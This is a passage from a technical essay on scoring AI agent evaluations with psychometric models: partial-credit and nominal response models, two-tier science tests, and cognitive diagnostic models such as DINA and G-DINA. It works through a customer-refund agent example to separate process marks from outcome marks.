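Qin and colleagues also asked five people to compare and rate 96 runs using only the logs, without knowing the official outcomes. When the raters preferred one run of a task to another, the checklist score matched their preference 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the version that includes the outcome. They gave failed runs an average of 7.9 out of 10 and successful runs 8.9. Adding the outcome made the score a worse measure of the progress the raters saw, but not necessarily of how useful the run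 was.

School tests have a similar problem with weights. According to *Chapter 12 Partial Credit Models*, from a course on educational measurement, test writers often set an item's maximum mark by how difficult it is or how long it takes. Neither is a good reason to give an item more weight in an estimate of ability. A hard item that strong and weak students fail equally often doesn't help estimate their ability, however many marks it carries.

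### Masters's partial-credit model

In 1982 the psychometrician Geoff Masters extended the Rasch model from right-or-wrong items to items with ordered scores. A typical item is √(7.5/0.3 − 16), where a student earns one point each for dividing to get 25, subtracting to get 9 and taking the square root to get 3.

Suppose an item has three possible scores, 0, 1 and 2. Masters's model starts by comparing neighbouring scores. Among attempts that score either 0 or 1, the chance of a 1 follows the Rasch formula. Here θ is ability, and the "step difficulty" δ₁ replaces the difficulty of the item:

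P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ₁)))

Rearranging this gives the ratio of the two probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to scores of 1 and 2:

P(1) / P(0) = exp(θ − δ₁)

P(2) / P(1) = exp(θ − δ₂)

Multiplying the two ratios gives P(2) / P(0) = exp(2θ − δ₁ − δ₂). The three probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes all of them:

P(0) = 1 / T

P(1) = exp(θ − δ₁) / T

P(2) = exp(2θ − δ₁ − δ₂) / T

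where T = 1 + exp(θ − δ₁) + exp(2θ − δ₁ − δ₂).

For an agent of ability 0.5 and a task with step difficulties of −0.5 and 1.0, the three terms of T are 1, exp(1.0) = 2.72 and exp(0.5) = 1.65, which add up to 5.37. Dividing each term by the total gives probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31 for scores of 0, 1 and 2. The expected score is 0.51 + 2 × 0.31, or 1.12 with unrounded probabilities.

Each step difficulty is the ability at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely. On this task, an agent with ability −0.5 is as likely to score 0 as 1, and an agent with ability 1.0 is as likely to score 1 as 2. Between those two abilities, 1 is the most likely score.

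Two related models each change one assumption. Eiji Muraki's generalized partial-credit model (1992) multiplies each θ − δ by a slope that can differ between items. An item with a steep slope separates strong agents from weak ones sharply, so its points count for more in the ability estimate. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model (1969) uses one Rasch-like curve for the probability of reaching at least 1 and another for the probability of reaching at least 2, instead of comparing neighbouring scores. The table uses an ability of 0.5 and the values −0.5 and 1.0 in all three models.

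| Model | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| Generalized partial credit, slope 2 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Graded response, slope 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.11 |

The models give similar expected scores but different probabilities, because the same two numbers have different meanings in different models. Analysts normally estimate these numbers from data, and the fitted models often give similar results.

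In Masters's model, as in the Rasch model, the ability estimate for a given set of tasks depends only on total points. If each correct mark earns one point, the two agents from earlier get the same estimate, because each had 70 correct process marks and 70 correct outcome marks. They get the same estimate even though the second had 30 lucky-correct results and the first had none.

### Two ways to be half right

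An agent that gets both marks wrong belongs at the bottom and one that gets both right belongs at the top, but agents that get only one right are harder to rank. One agent knows that Chen Silva's refund must go to the gift card but gives in and sends it to the Mastercard. Another wrongly believes that all refunds go to gift cards, and so sends this one to the right card. If each correct mark earns a point, both agents score 1.

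An evaluator could instead rank one kind of half-right result above the other. Suppose two agents each get both marks right on 50 of 100 tasks and both wrong on 20. On the remaining 30, the first agent gets only the process right and the second only the outcome. With one point per mark, each agent has 130 points out of 200. With 1 point for only the outcome, 2 for only the process and 3 for both, the first agent leads by 210 to 180. Swapping the 1 and the 2 gives the second agent the same lead. The evaluator could use Masters's model with either ranking, and it would give the higher ability to the agent with more points, so the choice of ranking would decide which agent looked more able.

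The scale from 0 to 3 is also a weighted sum, with 2 points for a right process and 1 for a right outcome. The two agents with 70 correct marks of each kind would still tie, with 210 points each. To separate them, the credit for one mark has to depend on the other. If a lucky-correct result earned nothing, a right process alone earned 1 point and both together earned 2, the first agent would have 140 points and the second 110.

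There are good reasons to rank the right process higher. An agent that has the refund rule right but gives in to customers may need only a final check, while an agent that has the rule wrong will fail with other customers.

But either mark can be misleading. The misread fact may have been irrelevant, the process standard may have excluded a valid method, or the answer key may have been too strict. A ranking should therefore account for how reliable each mark is, as well as what it is meant to measure.

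The word "step" can also mislead here. In the arithmetic problem, each higher score includes the work that earned the lower one. But an agent that goes from a lucky correct result to a right process with a wrong outcome has gained the process mark and lost the outcome mark. The model can still describe how often each score occurs, but the scores aren't stages that agents go through in order.

### Testing an order against the data

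R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model (1972) doesn't assume an order. Each of the four results has its own slope a and intercept c, and the probability of result r is

P(r) = exp(a_r θ + c_r) / (the sum of the same expression over all four results)

Only differences between results matter, so an analyst can set the slope and intercept for "both wrong" to 0. The ratio of any two results r and s is then

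P(r) / P(s) = exp((a_r − a_s)θ + (c_r − c_s))

Of any two results, the one with the larger slope becomes more common relative to the other as ability rises, so the slopes give the order of the results. The invented example below sets all the intercepts to 0.

| Result | Slope | Share at ability −1 | Share at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0 | 46% | 9% |
| Lucky-correct | 0.4 | 31% | 14% |
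| Right process, wrong outcome | 1.2 | 14% | 31% |
| Both right | 1.6 | 9% | 46% |

Among the weaker agents, lucky-correct results outnumber right processes with wrong outcomes by more than two to one, and among the stronger agents the ratio is reversed. These data would support ranking a right process with a wrong outcome above a lucky-correct result. The slopes also serve as scores, so a lucky-correct result would earn a quarter of full credit and a right process alone three quarters.

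To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the analyst refits the model with the two middle slopes forced to be equal. If both results deserve the same credit, this simpler model should fit almost as well. The usual test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the data. If only one pair of slopes is forced to be equal and the sample is reasonably large, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

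The answer still depends on what the test measures, because the model estimates ability from the same marks whose order is in question. If the test has many process marks and few outcome marks, the estimated ability will mostly be the ability to meet process standards, which will make a right process look more valuable.

Two independent marks would produce exactly the slopes in the table if the process mark had a slope of 1.2 and the outcome mark a slope of 0.4. The outcome mark's slope might be low because the outcome depends less on ability, but an unreliable answer key would also lower it. If the key is unreliable, the evaluator should fix it before concluding that outcomes deserve less credit.

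The model also needs results from many agents across a wide range of ability, because each task has three slopes and three intercepts to estimate. An analyst with few agents could assume the slopes are the same for all tasks of one type. Nobody appears to have tested the order of agents' process and outcome marks in this way.

Some researchers instead look to the step difficulties in Masters's model for evidence about the order. In the worked example, the first step difficulty (−0.5) was lower than the second (1.0). If the two values were swapped, psychometricians would call the steps disordered. An agent of ability 0.5 would then score 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.31, 0.19 and 0.51, and 1 would not be the most likely score at any ability.

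Disordered steps show that the middle score is rare, but not that it is in the wrong place in the order. Masters's model assumes the order of the scores, and the expected score rises with ability whatever the step difficulties are. Psychometricians have long disagreed about what disordered steps mean. David Andrich treats them as a sign that the scores are not working as intended, while Raymond Adams, Margaret Wu and Mark Wilson argued in 2012 that steps can be disordered even when the scores are in the correct order.

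When the score is the sum of two marks, the gap between the steps does reveal something else. Masters's model implies that

P(1)² / (P(0) × P(2)) = exp(δ₂ − δ₁)

If the two marks were independent among agents of the same ability, this ratio would be at least 4, so δ₂ would exceed δ₁ by at least 1.39. The gap of 1.5 in the worked example is just large enough. A smaller gap, or disordered steps, would mean the marks agree more often than ability alone can explain. A sound process may really lead to a correct outcome on that task, or the judge may have marked the process more generously knowing that the run had passed.

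### Answers and reasons in science tests

Science teachers have a similar problem, because students can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In 1988 the education researcher David Treagust described how to develop tests from pairs of multiple-choice questions. The first question, or "tier", in each pair asks for the answer and the second asks for the reason. These two-tier tests are the closest precedent in human testing for scoring an agent on outcome and process.

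Test developers often expect the reason to be harder than the answer, but this varies between tests and topics. On a test about light that 2,382 secondary students took in Korea and Singapore, reasons were harder on average than answers (a Rasch difficulty of −0.02 against −0.61). On Lawson's Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning, which 582 American undergraduates took, reasons were slightly harder than answers in problems about combinations (0.02 against −0.16) but much easier in problems about proportions (−0.40 against 0.57).

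Even these differences are ambiguous. The analysis set the students' average ability to 0 on each tier separately, so a tier might look easier because the students were more able on it. Similarly, if agents pass more process checks than outcome checks, they may be good at reading situations, or the process questions may be easy.

On Lawson's test, the ability to answer and the ability to give reasons correlated at 0.99 for two of the four topics. For those topics, the second tier makes the estimate more precise but adds almost no new information about the student, so a single score loses little. On the light test, the correlations within a topic were 0.72 and 0.92, so a student's two abilities could differ more.

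Researchers have used partial-credit models on such tests for years. Liu, Lee and Linn (2011), in *An Investigation of Explanation Multiple-Choice Items in Science Assessment*, applied one to the results of 794 middle-school students who gave reasons either in their own words or by choosing from a list. Researchers using these models still have to decide how to score a right answer with a wrong reason and a wrong answer with a right reason, and their choice can change the results a lot.

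Scotti di Uccio, Colantonio and colleagues (2019), in *Design and validation of a two-tier questionnaire*, tried six scoring rules on a quantum mechanics test taken by 445 physics students and high-school teachers. The test has ten pairs of questions. In each pair, the first question, or tier, checks factual knowledge and the second checks reasoning about the same topic. Reliability in the table is roughly the share of variation in estimated ability that reflects real differences between people.

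| Rule | Only facts right | Only reasoning right | Both right | Average share of maximum | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26% | 0.36 |
| Simple sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 48% | 0.62 |
| Facts count double | 2 | 1 | 3 | 51% | 0.59 |
| Reasoning counts double | 1 | 2 | 3 | 45% | 0.56 |
| Reasoning counts only with facts | 1 | 0 | 2 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Facts count only with reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.54 |

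Who did well depended on the scoring rule. When both tiers had to be right, only 4.3% of people earned more than half the available credit. Results under that rule and under "facts count double" matched barely more often than chance on who had passed that halfway mark (kappa = 0.08).

Scotti di Uccio and colleagues prefer the simple sum, which had the highest reliability and no items that fit the model badly, though its advantage over the other partial-credit rules is small. For "reasoning counts double", the paper reports a reliability of 0.56 but a separation index, another way of expressing reliability, that implies 0.62. One of the two reported figures is probably a misprint. If the misprint is the reliability, that rule ties with the simple sum.

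The case against requiring both tiers looks stronger, but part of the difference arises because that rule allows only two possible scores for each pair of questions, which gives less information for telling people apart. The rule also made the test very hard for this group. Even if it measures ability poorly, it can still be right for a decision in which a half-right answer is useless.

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multilevel Rasch Modeling of Two-Tier Multiple Choice Test*, compared scoring rules on Lawson's test with data from four very different populations. How well each rule fit depended on the population and item design, and no rule, including the simple sum, was best for all four populations. They propose a three-step process for building a mixed scoring model to suit a particular test or population, and their mixed models had the most reliable fit.

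A mixed model would help a teacher who always tests similar students. It would be less useful for comparing populations, since a difference in scores could come from different scoring rules. New AI models may behave like new populations, since violation rates in Luo and colleagues' audit changed sharply from one Claude model to the next. A scoring rule tuned on one AI model might fit its successor badly.

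### When one number is enough

A single score is easiest to defend when it serves a specific decision. If a shop will accept only refunds that are correct and comply with its policy, it needs the share of tasks with both marks right. If it can put a price on each kind of failure, it can use those prices as weights. Either score measures how useful the agent is to that shop, and another business could reasonably choose a different rule.

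Treating a single number as an estimate of ability requires more evidence. The process and outcome marks should rise and fall together across agents, as they nearly did for two topics on Lawson's test. If the scoring rule ranks one half-right result above the other, the nominal model should support the same order across task types and generations of agents. The score should also predict results on new tasks about as well as the two separate marks do. Until someone has made these checks, a partial-credit score for agents rests on an untested assumption about what ability means.

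Otherwise evaluators should report the pair, and preferably the number of tasks with each of the four results. Developers need the pair in any case, because an agent that misreads the policy and an agent that ignores it need different fixes. Some education researchers have already moved in this direction. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, for example, analyse the patterns of answers and reasons on part of Lawson's test, for students from fourth grade to college in the United States and China. The four counts take up little more space than a single score. Readers can calculate any of the joint scores from them, but can't tell from a score of 65% whether the agent was often lucky or often failed at the last step.

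## How does a diagnostic model infer skills from right and wrong answers?

The four counts describe what an agent did. A cognitive diagnostic model (CDM) infers the agent's skills from the pattern of marks.

### Profiles, the Q-matrix, guesses and slips

Most CDMs record those skills as a mastery profile, a list with a 1 for each skill the agent has and a 0 for each it lacks. If the skills are reading the situation and choosing the action, an agent has one of four profiles: both skills, reading only, choosing only, or neither.

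The Q-matrix is a table in which experts mark the skills each item requires. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Shang, Erosheva and Xu, 2022) reproduces a much-studied example, which lists eight skills for 20 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students answered. The problem 3/4 − 3/8 requires two of these skills, finding a common denominator and subtracting the numerators, so its row has a 1 in those two columns and a 0 in the other six.

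A Q-matrix for Chen Silva's refund could look like this:

| Item | Reading the situation | Choosing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: how did the customer pay? | 1 | 0 |
| Probe: where does the policy allow refunds to go? | 1 | 0 |
| Action: issue the refund | 1 | 1 |

The model gives each item two error rates. The slip parameter, s, is the probability that a test-taker with all the required skills gets the item wrong. The guessing parameter, g, is the probability that a test-taker who lacks at least one of those skills gets it right.

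The names "slip" and "guess" are a little misleading. Zhang and colleagues describe carelessness as only one of several reasons why answers depart from the Q-matrix. A test-taker may also use a strategy the experts did not think of, or the item may need a skill they left out. The agent that believes all refunds go to gift cards succeeds consistently, but the model would still treat its success as guessing.

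DINA, one of the simplest and most studied CDMs, assumes that an item needs all of its listed skills. (The name stands for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate".) Write α = 1 if the test-taker has a skill and q = 1 if the item requires it. Then

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … 

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

A skill that the item doesn't require has q = 0 and contributes a factor of 1 to η. So η is 1 if the test-taker has every required skill, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 − s. If any required skill is missing, η is 0 and the probability is g.

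### One diagnosis in full

Suppose the guessing parameter is 0.2 for each probe and 0.3 for the action, and the slip parameter is 0.1 for all three. Before seeing any marks, the analyst considers the four profiles equally likely. The agent then answers both probes correctly but issues the wrong refund.

For each profile, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the three marks. This assumes local independence, meaning that the marks are unrelated once the skills are known. The analyst then divides each product by the sum of all four products, 0.704, to get the posterior probability, the probability of the profile given the marks.

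| Profile | First probe right | Second probe right | Action wrong | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| Reading only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.81 |
| Choosing only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.04 |

The most likely explanation is that the agent can read the situation but can't choose the action. Adding up the probabilities of all the profiles that include a skill gives the probability that the agent has it, which is 0.92 for reading and 0.15 for choosing.

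The probability that the agent has both skills and slipped is still 0.12. If the agent also failed a second action item with the same parameters, the probability of "both skills" would drop to 0.02 and that of "reading only" would rise to 0.89.

The result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the marks. Suppose 70% of the agents in the population have both skills and 10% have each of the other three profiles. The same three marks then make "both skills" and "reading only" equally likely, at 0.48 each. A developer who knows that most agents of this type have both skills should be slower to conclude from one wrong refund that this agent can't choose.

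The same arithmetic applies to a correct result reached by luck. If the agent gets both probes wrong but the refund right, the probability that it lacks the reading skill is 0.97.

### When one skill is enough, or some skill helps

DINA suits tasks where every step is necessary. On other tasks, either of two skills may be enough. An agent might find out how a customer paid by searching the order records or by asking the customer. For such items there is DINO, which replaces "and" with "or":

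η = 1 − (1 − α₁)^q₁ × (1 − α₂)^q₂ × …

Here η is 1 if the test-taker has at least one of the required skills. The rest of the formula is the same as in DINA.

The choice of rule can change the diagnosis. If the analyst applied DINO to the refund action, "both skills" and "reading only" would have the same 0.1 chance of failing it. After two correct probes and a wrong refund, each would have a posterior of 0.42. The failed action would no longer be evidence that an agent that reads well lacks the choosing skill. DINO would describe this task poorly, since an agent that reads the policy and then ignores it does not issue the right refund.

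Many items fall between the two rules, because a test-taker with some of the skills does better than one with none. On a multiple-choice question, partial knowledge may rule out a few of the wrong answers. G-DINA, which Jimmy de la Torre published in 2011, gives each combination of the required skills its own probability of success. For an item with two skills it is

P(correct) = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂

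Suppose agents issue the right refund 20% of the time with neither skill, 40% with reading only, 30% with choosing only and 90% with both. Then β₀ is 0.2, β₁ for reading is 0.2 and β₂ for choosing is 0.1. These add up to 0.5, so β₁₂, the extra benefit of having both skills, is the 0.4 needed to reach 0.9. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero would turn the formula back into DINA.

G-DINA's flexibility requires more parameters. It needs four for an item with two skills and eight for an item with three, while DINA needs two for any item. The reduced reparameterized unified model is a compromise. It multiplies the success rate of a test-taker who has all the required skills by a penalty for each missing skill, so an item with two skills needs three parameters. If the full rate is 0.9 and the penalties are 0.5 for reading and 0.4 for choosing, an agent with neither skill succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%,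 of the time.

### Profiles that no amount of data can separate

In the worked example, "choosing only" and "neither" ended with the same posterior, 0.04, because under DINA the two profiles have the same probability of producing any set of marks. An agent without the reading skill has a 0.2 chance of getting each probe right and a 0.3 chance of getting the action right, whether or not it can choose.

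The posteriors for "neither" and "choosing only" will always be in the same ratio as their starting probabilities. If the analyst had started with "neither" four times as likely as "choosing only", it would still be four times as likely at the end. Adding more probes, refunds or agents wouldn't help tell the two apart, because none of these items tests choosing on its own.

This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that more than one set of parameter values fits the distribution of the data. An obvious fix is to add an item that supplies all the facts and asks only for the action. If this item has a guessing parameter of 0.2 and a slip parameter of 0.1, and the agent from the example gets it wrong, the posterior probability is 0.046 for "neither" and 0.006 for "choosing only".

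But these calculations assume that the analyst already knows the guessing and slip parameters. Usually the analyst has to estimate them from the same marks, which requires more from the test. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly what DINA needs. They assume that every profile occurs in the population and that test-takers with the required skills do better on each item than those without. The parameters are then identifiable if and only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

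- For every skill, at least one item requires that skill and no other.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have exactly the same pattern of 1s and 0s across the remaining items.

A test of one skill needs at least three items because a shorter test has more unknowns than the data can determine. With two items, there are five unknowns: two guessing parameters, two slip parameters and the share of test-takers who have the skill. The right and wrong answers can form four patterns, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers. With three items, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

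With the extra choosing item, the refund example has four items, but only two require choosing. Gu and Xu's later work shows that infinitely many sets of parameters would fit the data from this design. Adding a fifth item, either a second refund or a second test of choosing alone, solves the problem.

The condition on the remaining items is easier to overlook. A benchmark might have one item that tests only reading, one that tests only choosing, and eight that require both. Each skill has plenty of items, but the benchmark fails the condition because the eight items left after setting aside the single-skill ones all require both skills. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on a test with this structure, with every guessing parameter set to 0.2. Two solutions fit the data equally well. One put the guessing parameters of the two single-skill items at 0.20 each, and the other put them at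 0.32 and 0.05. A pass on the second item multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skill it tests by 4 under the first solution and by about 18 under the other.

A test of three skills can meet all the conditions with six items, one for each skill alone and one for each pair. The review by Zhang and colleagues gives a minimum of nine items and leaves out the condition on the remaining items. When Gu and Xu simulated this six-item test, the mean squared error of the slip estimates fell from 0.061 with 400 test-takers to 0.013 with 2,000.

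Many established tests don't meet the conditions. In the fraction test, only two of the eight skills, separating a whole number from a fraction and subtracting numerators, have an item that tests no other skill. The eight skills allow 256 possible profiles, but under DINA the 20 items can sort them into only 58 groups.

Some tests have room for only two items per skill. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, show that two items for reading alone and two for choosing alone are enough if the two skills are related in the population. If the skills are independent, as in the worked example with its four equally common profiles, the test amounts to two separate two-item tests, each with too many unknowns. In simulations, estimates also improved slowly with more data when the skills were nearly independent. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022)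 reports the same pattern in a related family of models, where three items per skill are always enough and two are enough for almost all parameter values.

G-DINA includes DINA as a special case, so its parameters can be identifiable for all values only if the Q-matrix meets the same three conditions. Nobody has established the exact minimum requirements for G-DINA. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (Wu, Martinková and Erosheva, 2026) restates a 2017 result by Gongjun Xu that it is sufficient to have two single-skill items for each skill, plus at least one further item on which having that skill makes a difference.

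### Estimating the parameters

To estimate the guessing and slip parameters directly, an analyst would need to know which skills each test-taker has, but inferring those skills requires the parameters. Analysts usually solve this with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between inferring the skills and estimating the parameters.

The algorithm starts with rough values for the parameters and for the share of test-takers with each profile, and uses them to calculate every test-taker's posterior probabilities, as in the worked example. It then counts each test-taker partly toward each profile, in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose 1,000 agents attempt the refund, and the posteriors imply that 600 of them have both skills. If 510 of those 600 got it right, the new slip parameter is 90/600, or 0.15. If 100 of the other 400 got it right, the new guessing parameter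 is 0.25. The algorithm updates the share of each profile in the same way and repeats the cycle until the numbers stop changing. The result can depend on the starting values, so Gu and Xu ran the algorithm from ten random starting points and kept the best solution.

Inferring skills this way requires many test-takers. Zhang and colleagues cite a recommendation of 500 for a DINA model with five skills, and more complex models need more. Few agent evaluations include nearly that many systems; Li and colleagues, for example, tested 18.

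The other obstacle is that the number of profiles doubles with each added skill. K skills give 2^K profiles, which is 4 for two skills, 32 for five and more than a million for 20. For each test-taker, the EM algorithm has to calculate the probability of every profile. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, which uses 28 skills, avoids this by estimating one profile for each language model directly.

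An analyst can also reduce the number of profiles by assuming that some skills depend on others. Assuming that an agent can't have the choosing skill without the reading skill rules out the "choosing only" profile and breaks the tie in the worked example. But the marks provide no evidence for this assumption, and an agent could be bad at finding facts and still act well when someone supplies them.

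Another option is to assume that a single general ability makes every skill more likely. With eight skills, the model then needs 16 numbers, two per skill, to describe how common each skill profile is, instead of 255.

When there are too few test-takers to estimate guessing and slip parameters, the analyst can use a simpler method that doesn't need them. The analyst writes down the marks each profile would earn if nobody guessed or slipped, then picks the profile that differs from the actual marks on the fewest items. In the refund example, "both skills" would earn three right answers, "reading only" would earn two right answers and then a wrong one, and the other two profiles would earn three wrong answers. The agent's marks match "reading only" exactly. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of method works with any sample size, but a fitted model is more accurate when the analyst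 has the right model and enough data. The simpler method also gives no probability, so a developer can't see how likely it is that the agent slipped.

### When the Q-matrix is wrong

These inferences depend on the Q-matrix, a set of expert judgments that can be wrong. In *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, Rupp and Templin (2008) studied the effect of such errors by changing one Q-matrix entry for each item in a DINA test of four skills. Leaving out a required skill inflated the item's slip parameter, and adding an unnecessary skill inflated its guessing parameter. When the changes removed a combination of skills from the Q-matrix altogether, the model often misclassified test-takers who had that combination.

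In the refund example, suppose issuing the right refund also requires a third skill, standing firm when the customer asks for something else, and the Q-matrix omits it. Suppose also that half the agents that can read and choose stand firm. Those agents succeed 90% of the time and the others 30%, for an average of 60%, so the estimated slip parameter is about 0.4 instead of 0.1. A wrong refund is then weaker evidence that an agent lacks one of the two listed skills. For the agent in the worked example, the probability of "reading only" falls from 0.81 to 0.60, and the probability of "both skills" rises from 0.12 to 0.34.

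Suppose the Q-matrix wrongly marks a probe as requiring choosing as well as reading. Agents with only the reading skill will still answer it correctly 90% of the time, but the model will group them with agents that lack a required skill. If the profiles are equally common, the guessing parameter will be estimated at about 0.43 instead of 0.2.

An unusually high guessing or slip parameter is therefore a reason to check the item's row in the Q-matrix. It could also mean that the item is easy to pass by a shortcut or that its answer key is wrong, so the number alone doesn't show what to fix.

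Physics educators used the model's output this way in *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026). Content experts wrote the Q-matrices, and DINA then suggested changes. Three coders reviewed each suggestion and revised the Q-matrix only if all three agreed. The analysis suggested that one item also required Newton's second law. Overall, the experts changed few entries.

In principle, a computer could find the whole Q-matrix from the marks. Gu and Xu proved that the three conditions for DINA are also enough to identify the Q-matrix, apart from the order of its columns. But the Q-matrix for the fraction test has 20 × 8 = 160 entries, so there are 2^160 possible matrices, too many to try one by one. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as starting from an expert's Q-matrix or favouring matrices with few 1s. The columns of a Q-matrix found this way have no labels, so someone still has to look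 at the items marked 1 in each column and decide what skill they share.

Even with a correct Q-matrix, the diagnosis is only as specific as the list of skills. For example, the diagnosis "can't choose the action" covers both an agent that gives in to customers and one that can't operate the refund tool.

### Mastered or not, or somewhere in between?

CDMs with two levels per skill suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to retrain an agent on the refund policy. *Examining Parameter Invariance in a General Diagnostic Classification Model* argues for discrete skills in formally taught school subjects, where a curriculum consists of separate objectives that a student has or hasn't met. Some agent skills may also be discrete. For example, an agent whose instructions omit the refund rule can't apply it, however capable it is otherwise.

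Many skills develop gradually, though, and treating them as all-or-nothing can produce very confident mistakes. Suppose an agent answers 14 of 20 reading probes correctly, each with a guessing parameter of 0.2 and a slip parameter of 0.1. An agent with the skill should get about 18 right, and one without it about 4. This agent fits neither case well, but the model allows only these two possibilities. With equal starting probabilities, it puts the probability that the agent has the skill above 99.9%. With 11 right answers, the probability would be 10%. A developer who saw only the diagnosis would not learn that the agent misreads three situations in ten.

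The boundary between having and lacking a skill can also move. In real test data, more able populations have tended to produce higher thresholds for mastery. If the same happened with AI agents, an agent classified as having a skill might be classified as lacking it once the analyst refits the model with stronger successors.

Item response theory (IRT) treats abilities as continuous, so it has no built-in boundary between having a skill and lacking it. In the usual multidimensional version, the probability of success depends on a weighted sum of the agent's reading and choosing abilities. A very high reading ability can therefore make up for a low choosing ability, which is wrong for a task that needs both. Other versions don't allow this compensation, but they still place the agent on a scale, and someone has to decide how low an ability must be to need repair.

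Shang and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their partial-mastery models, each skill has a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the test-taker applies the skill on a given item. An agent with a reading score of 0.7 would answer a probe correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If its choosing score is 0.5, it applies both skills on 35% of refunds and succeeds on 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 51% of them. On the fraction test and an English test, these models fit the data better than ordinary CDMs and sometimes led to quite different conclusions about what students had mastered.

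The theory behind partial-mastery models is less complete. Wu and colleagues published the first identifiability results for them in July 2026. Their general result shows that the number of solutions is finite for almost all parameter values, but doesn't prove that there is only one.

A more modest change is to give each skill several levels, such as none, basic and advanced. De la Torre, Qiu and Santos (2025) propose a general model for such skills in *The Generalized Cognitive Diagnosis Model Framework for Polytomous Attributes*, and they consider levels more useful to teachers than a yes or no. But with three levels, eight skills have 3^8 = 6,561 possible profiles instead of 256.

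Researchers don't always choose the model that matches their own view of the skill. Liu and Bian (2021) point out in *Model Selection for Cogitative Diagnostic Analysis of the Reading Comprehension Test* that reading specialists generally regard subskills as continuous, yet most earlier diagnostic studies of reading used models with only two levels for each subskill. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that no theory of capability is strictly better than the others, and that people who evaluate AI should state which one they use.

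An evaluator can check part of this question directly for agents by giving many of them a long series of items that require one skill and have similar difficulty. If most success rates cluster near a low value and a high value, two levels are a reasonable description. If the rates are spread out between them, a continuous or partial-mastery model is safer. The six systems in the earlier table from Li and colleagues read between 60% and 94% of situations correctly, with four of them between 83% and 89%, which doesn't look like two clusters. But those situations came from several very different environments, and an agent that has mastered some narrow reading skills and lacks others would also have a rate in the middle.

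## Can one model cover the reasoning and the action together?

The refund diagnosis in the previous section treated two probes and an action as separate pieces of evidence about an agent's skills. When marks for reasoning and action come from the same attempt at a task, they are usually related, because an agent that misreads a policy is more likely to break it. A joint model describes both marks and includes this relationship.

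### Two marks in one formula

Suppose each task gives a process mark R and an action mark A, which is an outcome mark for the chosen action. Each is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each also has its own row in the Q-matrix, so the action can require a skill that the process doesn't. The joint model is

P(R, A | skills) = P(R | skills) × P(A | R, skills)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first factor can be any diagnostic model for a single mark, such as DINA. The second lets the chance of a right action depend on the process mark as well as on the agent's skills.

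The example below uses one skill, applying a refund policy, and invented probabilities. Half of all agents have the skill.

| | With the skill | Without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Right process | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right action after a right process | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Right action after a wrong process | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An agent with the skill gets both marks right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and an agent without it with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If an agent gets both marks right, the posterior probability that it has the skill is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.12), or 0.87. For a lucky-correct result, the same calculation gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or 0.16.

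An evaluator who sees only a correct action would put the probability at 0.66. That figure averages two very different groups, the 71% of correct actions that follow a right process and the 29% that are correct by luck.

The correct action still raises the lucky agent's probability slightly, since a wrong process alone would put it at 0.11. The increase comes from assuming that skilled agents recover from a misreading more often than unskilled ones (60% against 40%). Skilled agents could instead recover less often, because an agent that applies rules carefully will follow a misread rule to the wrong refund, while a careless agent may ignore the rule and happen to choose correctly. If skilled agents acted correctly after only 30% of their misreadings, the correct action would lower the probability from 0.11 to 0.09. The formula allows an effect in either direction, and the analyst has to estimate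 it from data.

### Why marks from one attempt overlap

Most IRT models and CDMs assume local independence, which means that marks are unrelated once we know the latent skills. For two marks, the assumption is

P(R, A | skills) = P(R | skills) × P(A | skills)

In the example, agents with the skill act correctly 90% of the time after a correct process but only 60% after a wrong one. The process mark therefore helps predict the action even when we already know that the agent has the skill, so the assumption that the two marks are independent given the skill fails.

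Real marks could depend on each other because the process affects the action, or because the result influences the judge who marks the process. A record in an unfamiliar format may also cause the same agent to make two errors, one when it reads the record and another when it acts. Marks can depend on each other even though many language models answer each question without any memory of the others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that success on two items may depend on another factor that the ability estimate leaves out.

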